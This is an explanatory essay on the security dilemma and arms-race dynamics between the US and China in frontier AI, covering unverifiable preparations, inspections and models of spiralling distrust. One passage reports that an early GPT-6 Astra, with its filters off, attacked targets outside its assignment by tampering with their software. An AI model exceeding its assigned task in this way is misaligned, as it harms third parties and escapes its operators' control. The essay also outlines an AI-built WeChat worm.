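# Arms-race dynamics in frontier AI: unverifiable preparations and short decision times

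## What is an arms race, and is there one in frontier AI?

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military strength in response to each other, each for fear of falling behind. For roughly a decade, officials, company heads and journalists have applied the phrase to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. The main rivals are the United States and China, and a handful of firms within each country also compete for the lead. Scholars disagree about whether the phrase fits, largely because civilian companies build most of the technology for paying customers, but armies or intelligence services could later use the same systems.

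Kimi K3, a commercial model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is a good example. Two government bodies that test AI systems, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined how well it could break into computer networks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators had let the model in at the start. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at this kind of work. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can run it on their own machines.

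Moonshot's customers use K3 as an office tool, but a defence planner in Washington may see it as a Chinese program that sometimes breaks into networks, with a better version on the way, and both views fit the facts. A planner in Beijing faces the same ambiguity with Claude Mythos, a model from the American firm Anthropic. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk, calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns.

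### The basic concepts

Force preparation is any build-up that its owner could later use against a rival, whatever the owner intends. This definition is broad enough to include data centres and models that write working exploits, as well as warships.

A state that prepares in this way purely to protect itself can still alarm its neighbours. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in a 1950 article. He argued that because there is no authority above states to protect them, each must look after itself by gathering power to be safe from the power of others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Since none can ever feel entirely secure, states keep gathering power.

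A year later, in *History and Human Relations*, the English historian Herbert Butterfield described the psychology behind the dilemma. A statesman knows he means no harm and forgets that the other side cannot see into his mind. He feels his own fear of the other side vividly but cannot feel its fear of him. When the rival arms, he can think of nothing he has done to provoke it, so he takes it as proof of hostility. The rival reasons the same way. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article made the idea central to the study of international relations, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

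An arms race can grow out of a security dilemma, but it can also come from ambition, when one side intends to attack. The difference matters for policy because reassurance can calm a frightened rival but may only encourage an aggressive one.

This literature constantly discusses preventive and pre-emptive attacks, which newspapers often confuse. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger over the coming years. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, from getting them. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike, within hours or days. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. Both kinds of attack become more tempting as the first-mover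 advantage grows, meaning what a side gains by acting or arriving first rather than second.

### What states and firms are building

States prepare in AI mainly by securing compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI), acquiring models that can find and exploit software weaknesses, building autonomous weapons, and putting AI into the systems that help commanders decide. The last two were already under way when Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018). He described tanks, aircraft and submarines that could detect targets and manoeuvre on their own, and AI in command centres and supply systems. He also distinguished two things a rival cannot know: how an army will use AI in battle, and how powerful the technology will become. The great powers of the 1930s faced the first uncertainty. They knew roughly what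 aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how well they would work together until Germany combined them in Poland and France.

Firms compete by planning training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and building data centres to carry them out. They also consider their rivals when choosing release dates. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected total AI-related spending in 2026 at about $840 billion in the United States and $220 billion in China, as reported in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). If one counts only capital spending by the big technology companies, the Chinese figure is about one-eighth of the American figure.

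The race between firms and the race between states are hard to separate. Governments can delay a firm's releases. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a report in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM series of models, had delayed its releases after Washington tightened its rules on how data centres rent out advanced chips. Security agencies also get involved in disputes between firms. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "distillation" (training their models on the outputs of American ones) on an aggressive scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Executives also cite foreign rivals in debates about domestic rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in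 August 2026 of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Some of these moves make it harder to judge a rival's capabilities. Meserole pointed out that commercial markets provide information about what each country's AI can do. Separating the two markets would remove that source of information, which he expected to sharpen the security dilemma.

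### The dispute over the label

The best-known case against the label is Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre, an American defence analyst, begins by saying that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries adopt such technologies across their whole economies, and he expects the largest long-run advantages to come from civilian uses.

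Scharre then applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires two or more states to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. The states must also be roughly equal in strength and have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Military budgets normally grow 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow more than 10 percent, and sometimes as much as 20 or 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and interdependence, but says they don't meet the one about spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a Pentagon budget of over $700 billion.

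On those figures, the Pentagon would have had to add $35 billion in a single year, an eightfold rise in its AI spending, for AI alone to lift the growth of its whole budget from 5 to 10 percent. Military AI could therefore expand very fast for years without meeting Wallace's definition of an arms race. Scharre's figure is also six years old. A bigger problem is that the $840 billion projected for 2026 exceeds the entire defence budget in his comparison and is mostly private money, which Wallace's test leaves out. Scharre argues that most private AI investment does not go into weapons, so counting it would make the word "arms" even less fitting. Whether one accepts that depends on whether a civilian data centre counts as force preparation, and a nervous rival may well decide that it does.

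Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma". Following the political scientist Charles Glaser, he notes that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter aggression. The harm comes from the rival's response. Each side may automate its forces to keep up with the other's speed, until war moves too fast for people to control. He allows that this resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other. He also warns that armies may cut corners on testing merely because they believe they are in a race.

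The case for calling frontier AI an arms race rests largely on what American leaders say and propose, often about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as something far more capable. Its account of the American race narrative includes a 2024 recommendation by a congressional commission that the government start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On the military side, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026),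 consider arms-race dynamics "already observable" and expect smaller wars to speed them up by serving as test grounds for AI weapons.

A race needs at least two participants, though, and nearly all of the rhetoric comes from one side. Rendall and colleagues, who think a race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, find that China does not yet appear bent on one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The same report nonetheless advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first. This fits the pattern Butterfield described, since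 a Chinese official who reads those recommendations cannot tell from them whether the United States would restrain itself.

On this evidence, "security dilemma" is a safer description than "arms race." American officials speak and budget as if they are in a race, but there is little evidence that China is racing toward the same goal. Still, each government has reason to fear what the other's civilian industry could become.

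Deciding whether the competition in frontier AI is an arms race would not tell us how dangerous it is, because arms races do not reliably cause war and wars can start without them. Wallace believed he had found a strong link between the two. Among serious disputes between 1816 and 1965, 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. Critics objected that he had counted many pairs of states in the two world wars as separate cases. When Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with different counting rules, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and ten of the thirteen wars in his sample did not follow such a build-up.

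### Where the competition stands in late 2026

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index. In its data to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The gap looked smaller in cyber skills. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports these figures in *Import AI 465* and adds that the gap widens somewhat on longer simulated attacks.

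In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap might be growing to as much as nine months because of tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation. At that time the top American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the top Chinese model scored 47, though a recent change in the index's method had somewhat lowered the Chinese models' scores relative to the American ones.

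Chinese state media give a different impression. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from 9 October, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That can be consistent with a lag of half a year, so each government can cite the figure that suits its argument. The percentage is the difference between two scores on one day, while the lag is how long ago American models had the lower score.

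All the lags measured in months also depend on release dates, which may hide part of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's figure, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to publish quickly. The article also reports an estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of that gap. If so, American progress speeds up Chinese progress, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than most people in Washington assume. Evidence about distillation is scarce, so the estimate of how much it narrows the lead is very uncertain.

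Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace their advances. He also wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that there would be room to go slower. Two days later, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea of a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological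 dominance. Amodei's aim of preserving the lead makes that reading plausible, even if he meant the lead only as a margin for safety.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that when she asked people in Washington how large a US lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better". A rival who hears that has little reason to expect the US ever to hold back.

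Both leaders restated their positions in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed any global regulation that could constrain AI. He now calls AI in general "superintelligence", so his use of the word doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, but he did not propose slowing down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said more bluntly that development comes first and fears should not restrict it. SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reported his remarks at third hand.

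The two governments do talk. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, from Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. It describes Xi as speaking of human control over AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Bessent also said that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

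## Why can't a rival tell defensive AI preparations from offensive ones?

A state that builds forts along its border frightens its neighbours less than one that buys long-range bombers, even if both only want to be safe. Robert Jervis explained the difference with two variables in his 1978 article on the security dilemma.

The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis separated the question of cost from that of timing. If a state must spend two dollars on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, each side answers the other's purchases with bigger ones, and the race speeds up. If fifty cents is enough, each response is smaller than the purchase that provoked it, and the build-up levels off. Timing matters once a crisis begins, when a large first-mover advantage may persuade even a peaceful state to attack first.

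Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When it is high, peaceful states can recognise one another, see an attack coming while the attacker is still buying weapons for it, and agree to ban offensive weapons. Forts are almost purely defensive because they cannot move. Most weapons are harder to classify. Tanks led the German breakthrough in France in 1940, but a well-placed reserve of French tanks could have stopped it.

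Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | A milder security dilemma: states still alarm each other, but each can restore its safety at modest cost. Most of history looks like this. |
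| **Outsiders can tell offence from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | "Doubly stable": states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between offense and defense, and they may be wrong. In 1914, European leaders expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first, but trenches and machine guns had already given defenders a huge advantage. Jervis thought Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

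In his nuclear example of a doubly stable world, both superpowers kept their missiles on submarines. These missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but were of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side could build more of them without weakening the other's deterrent. This works only as long as nobody learns to find submarines reliably.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful about worlds where defence has the advantage, because every state there buys defensive arms whatever its motives. Buying them therefore proves little, and a peaceful state must make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery concludes that a state can safely reveal its motives only if outsiders can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage.

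### Which world does frontier AI resemble?

Few dispute that offensive and defensive AI preparations are hard to tell apart, at least for cyber tools. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists the main offensive and defensive cyber skills of AI models and finds that they overlap heavily. A system that automatically tests a network for weak points can help its owner close them or help an intruder get in. The disagreement is about whether offense or defense has the advantage, which determines whether AI belongs in the doubly dangerous world or the milder one.

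*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI favours attackers. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. AI can also carry out attacks in minutes, before people can respond, and many organisations neglect even basic security.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) follows the political scientist Rebecca Slayton in judging the balance between offence and defence by what it costs each side to build and run a capable organisation. By this measure, AI favours attackers only if it cuts their costs faster than defenders' costs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that defenders have to spend the money. The richest technology firms do, and some pay teams to hunt for unknown flaws, but smaller organisations often don't. The balance may therefore favour defence at a large cloud company and attack at a provincial hospital in the same country, and a government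 has to worry about both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle the overall question. It warns that work on defensive tools may speed up offensive ones and unpredictably shift the balance between offense and defense, and it cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, James Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear first strike reliable, because the defender can use decoys and move its forces, and the attacker can never rehearse the real thing. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a contrasting thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from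 2030, then by 2040 navies would have a century's worth of progress, and the newest American missile submarines would face sensors that nobody had planned for. They do not predict this, but if it happened, it would remove the condition on which Jervis's doubly stable nuclear world depends.

Frontier AI does not fit neatly into any one of the four worlds. Badly defended computer networks are close to the doubly dangerous world, but nuclear forces, for now, are not. A planner who is unsure which case applies will probably prepare for the worse one, and the outbreak of war in 1914 suggests that believing in the worse case can lead to war even when the belief is mistaken.

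### Civilian technology and the "dead zone"

Jervis mostly compared weapons with other weapons. An outsider looking at AI must first work out whether what they see has any military purpose. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), therefore redefine distinguishability as the ease of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They consider the technology's physical appearance, how much of their development path the military and civilian versions share, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Warships score high because they look different from cargo ships. Biotechnology scores low, partly because some lethal agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

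Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more an inspector might learn about unrelated military capabilities. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but they occupy a few specialised sites, so inspecting a power reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who visits a shipyard to check a limit on battleships, however, may also learn about many other vessels.

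Arms control is easiest for specialised technologies whose military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones, such as long-range ballistic missiles. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is specialised, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Ships and aircraft are widely used, but military ones are easy to recognise, so states can monitor them from a distance or give inspectors limited access. When a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to identify, arms control requires thorough inspections that states consider too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves and found that arms control had failed for almost all of those in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space systems.

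In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone. They think armies could convert some civilian AI systems to military use in hours instead of months, because most of the work is in software and data. They also expect AI to move other technologies into the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and added missile launchers could pass for an ordinary cargo ship.

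Vaynman and Volpe do not think military AI must remain hard to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while the space rockets still stood above ground. The two became easy to tell apart because the military wanted missiles that could survive an attack and the space agencies wanted to lift heavy payloads, though neither was trying to help arms control. Vaynman and Volpe hope that an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms could deliberately make military AI easy to distinguish.

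The evidence for the dead zone is a pattern across two dozen cases that Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves. They accept that politics also matters, and in a 2026 book Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign agreements. Still, the pattern suggests that goodwill alone would not be enough for Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement.

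### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the problem behind the dead zone. Any deal has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, but inspections also reveal information that would help the other side in a war. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal too much, no deal can work, even when both sides would be better off with one.

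Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that watches it. If the first state refuses inspections, a deal can hold only when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. $k$ is the cost of one period of secret work, $\lambda$ is the chance that the work succeeds in that period, $W$ is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once armed, and $V$ is what it gets if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. $S$ is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and $\tau$ is the chance that the rival's spies and satellites detect work that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor $\delta$ is less than one, so future gains count for less than present ones. If $\lambda$ is 10 percent and $\tau$ is 20 percent, the chance that the secret comes out in a given period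 is 28 percent.

AI makes this condition harder to meet. Outside intelligence detects less military work when it looks like civilian work, so $\tau$ is low, and leaders who expect AGI to be decisive will assign a very high $W$. The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when the secret work succeeds, which is reasonable for a nuclear test but doubtful for an AI system that stays inside the laboratory. A state that could hide its success might keep collecting the rewards of compliance.

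Letting inspectors in raises $\tau$, but it also improves the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict and worsens the inspected state's. The more widely a state uses the technology, the more inspectors are likely to learn.

History fits this account reasonably well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would expose its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited construction of battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. The prospects for AI agreements therefore depend heavily on how much a rival can learn without inspections.

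### What a rival sees

A foreign analyst can see the halls, cooling equipment and power lines of a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The owner says it serves office workers and programmers, and it probably does. But the same chips could also train a model for an intelligence agency or run thousands of copies of a hacking program, and the building would look the same from outside.

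Jervis noted that a new railway alarms a neighbour most when it has no commercial value, because its purpose must then be military. By that test, a data centre with paying customers ought to be reassuring, but its commercial business could easily hide military work. Another old test is whether a state is arming beyond its needs. In January 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, observed that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it needed more weapons for. Nobody can apply this test to compute with much confidence, because there is no agreed amount that a civilian economy needs.

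A model that finds software flaws is harder still to interpret, because a rival could know everything about the model and still not know whether it was meant for defence or attack. In 2026 a small Californian security firm, Calif, used AI to find a flaw in WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app. According to The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk*, finding the flaw took two days. Within another week Calif had built a worm, a program that spreads by itself from phone to phone. The worm took over an account by placing a call that the victim did not have to answer. Calif said this would once have taken a larger team months.

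Calif never released the worm. ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, about the flaw in July. Calif published its findings in September. Tencent fixed the flaw on its own servers, thanked the researchers and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜，通告腾讯后已修正* (2026), noted that an attacker would first have to be among the victim's contacts. It described the episode as a safety experiment stopped in time, and concluded that AI speeds up attackers and defenders alike.

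By that account, Americans did a Chinese company a favour. But they also showed that a few people in California could build a tool to hijack WeChat, which has about 1.4 billion monthly users. Calif had told the White House about the flaw as well as Tencent. Kuo and Wu report in *For China, a mock AI attack on WeChat* that the discovery rattled Chinese analysts. Zhao Minghao, a scholar of the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the ability to disrupt a platform of that size "a new type of nuclear weapon", according to i24NEWS, citing the New York Times. Beijing knows about this flaw only because Calif chose to report it, and it cannot know how many others American firms or agencies have found and kept secret.

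OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, raises the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this kind of policy differential access, which is meant to help defenders more than attackers.

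An American bank may find that reassuring, but a Chinese bank, which can hardly expect to be chosen as a tester, may conclude that an American company is keeping a weapon for itself and its friends. The safeguards also leave the capability in place. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. It did so by tampering with software the targets relied on, although nobody had asked it to. Outsiders cannot see who is able to switch the filters off.

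Even if Astra's chosen users only repaired American networks, China might not feel safer, because a country with secure networks has less to fear from retaliation if it attacks someone else's. Jervis observed that aggressors can use defenses too, citing criminals' use of bulletproof vests and Hitler's line of forts.

A laboratory that tightens its secrecy gives rivals less evidence of its intentions. Suppose a leading Chinese laboratory stops publishing papers, moves its best researchers to a guarded site and delays its next model. It would have good defensive reasons, since CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal Chinese AGI. But Washington could see the same steps as the start of a secret military project. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that most measures to protect AI from attack give their owner little extra power to attack others. That is true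 of locks and guards, but concealment also removes information that might have reassured a rival.

Partial openness can also be ambiguous. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model on a top-secret government network to help the US nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks. Vaynman and Volpe take the announcement as a sign that AI work will stay fairly public. A Chinese analyst might instead notice that an AI company was working with a nuclear weapons agency on a network outsiders could not inspect.

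Outsiders can badly misjudge why a state is being secretive, as they did with Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

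### What outsiders can measure

Without a company's help, an outsider can watch its buildings go up, estimate how much power they use, track its chip purchases and test any model it releases. The company's algorithms, unpublished weights, unreleased models and the way it divides compute between projects stay hidden unless someone leaks or steals them.

Satellite images can show that a large site exists and roughly how big it is. Analysts count cooling units and transformers, compare them with permits and power contracts, and estimate how much electricity the site could use. They can check this method only against sites whose owners publish figures, so its accuracy is least certain for sites that someone wants to hide. Ordinary photographs also cannot show whether a finished hall is full of chips or still half empty.

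Estimating capability from power use takes several more steps, and each adds error. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst knows for certain that a site draws one gigawatt. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses between one and two kilowatts, the site holds between 500,000 and a million chips. If the owner devotes between 20 and 80 percent of them to training a new model, the number of chips behind that model could be anywhere from 100,000 to 800,000, an eightfold range despite the exact power measurement. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for the same result would help the owner as much as a second data centre of the same size, and satellites cannot detect it.

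Chip purchases help a rival narrow the range of possibilities, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Rented and resold chips widen it again, since the buyer and the user may be in different countries.

Published models give the best evidence of what a rival can do. American and British government testers could examine Kimi K3 directly. But even a direct test may understate what a model can do. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model fails with little compute become possible when it has enough to think for longer. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. K3 succeeded in one of ten simulated attacks, which is too few to establish its true success rate. If that rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, a user who makes 44 attempts has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The model's danger therefore depends partly on how much compute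 its user gives it, which outsiders cannot see.

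## How does misreading a rival turn caution into a race?

A state that sees its rival arming and cannot tell why has two standard explanations, which call for opposite policies. Robert Jervis named them the spiral model and the deterrence model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe, but each answers the other's precautions with more of its own. Each round leaves both sides better armed and more afraid. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the security dilemma is the model's rational foundation. The remedy is reassurance, because threats confirm the other side's fears.

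In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor. It knows that its rivals don't plan to attack, so their weapons don't frighten it, and it takes concessions as a sign of weakness. War comes because the defenders armed too little or too late. People who favour this model usually cite the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, while those who favour the spiral model usually cite the outbreak of the First World War in 1914.

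The same build-up can support both models. Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain answered with more battleships. The list of ships launched fits either two nervous powers alarming each other or a German attempt to coerce Britain. The German emperor made matters worse by claiming in a newspaper interview that the fleet was meant for use against Japan, which the British found preposterous.

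Later events don't settle the question either. A rival that arms in reply to a state's buildup may be frightened or ambitious, and one that stops arming may be reassured or deterred. A state could learn more by holding back to see what its rival does, but under the deterrence model that restraint is dangerous. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies the point to AI: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression."

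### How careful states can still spiral

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that a build-up can rationally increase fear even when nobody is biased. So even leaders wise enough to avoid the failure of imagination that Butterfield described may not be able to avoid the spiral.

In Kydd's model, each state is either greedy or a security-seeker, and each has some private intelligence about the other. That intelligence can make a security-seeker trusting or fearful, and its rival does not know which. Striking first brings an advantage, so even two security-seekers can end up at war. Greedy states and fearful security-seekers build weapons, while trusting security-seekers may hold back. A state that sees its rival build up can therefore rule out the trusting kind, and correctly concludes that greed is more likely.

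A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one state thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its rival seeks only security. Security-seekers build up their forces with probability 0.8, because they are cautious, and aggressors do so with probability 0.9. The state then sees its rival build. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is a security-seeker becomes

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.8}{0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.9}=\frac{0.56}{0.83}\approx 0.67$$

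The state's belief barely changes, since both peaceful and aggressive rivals usually build. Now suppose that a state loses 10 if it is unarmed against an aggressor, and that building loses it 2 but removes the danger. With a 0.33 chance that the rival is an aggressor, staying unarmed has an expected loss of about 0.33 × 10 = 3.3. That is more than 2, so the state builds. Its rival reasons the same way and builds too, though both may be peaceful.

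Under these assumptions, holding back is the better choice only if the state is more than 80 percent sure that its rival is peaceful. At 0.7, it would have built even without seeing the rival do so. A more trusting state, starting at 0.82, would hold back at first. One build-up by its rival would lower its belief to 0.80. A second would lower it to 0.78, and the state would start building. This is a small example of a spiral, in which weak evidence accumulates until a state that was willing to wait decides to build.

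Suppose there is also a verifiably defensive posture, which 0.6 of security-seekers adopt but only 0.1 of aggressors, because it would get in the way of an attack. Seeing a rival adopt it raises the belief from 0.7 to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.6}{0.7\times 0.6+0.3\times 0.1}=\frac{0.42}{0.45}\approx 0.93$$

The expected cost of staying unarmed falls to about 0.7, well below the cost of building, so the state does better by not building. But this depends on aggressors rarely adopting the posture. If more than 35 percent of them did, the state's belief that a rival with this posture is a security-seeker would stay below 0.8, and it would build anyway. The posture also harms peaceful states that don't adopt it, because a rival that could have adopted it and didn't has only about a 0.51 probability of being a security-seeker.

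Kydd found that weak states, and states for which racing and war would be very expensive, are the most likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* takes the deterrence side with a second model, in which races arise because two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one is unsure how much military spending the other can bear. This supports the common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

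### The German bomb and the missile gap

Both models concern a rival's intentions, but states also misjudge their rivals' capabilities. Two of the most expensive arms build-ups of the twentieth century began with such mistakes.

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms could split. Physicists who had fled the Nazis knew how good their former colleagues were and feared a German atomic bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. A country that only wanted to keep its options open would have stopped sales just as a country making a bomb would.

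Germany did start a uranium programme, but in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. The work shrank to a modest research effort that never produced a working reactor. That year the American army took charge of the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak.

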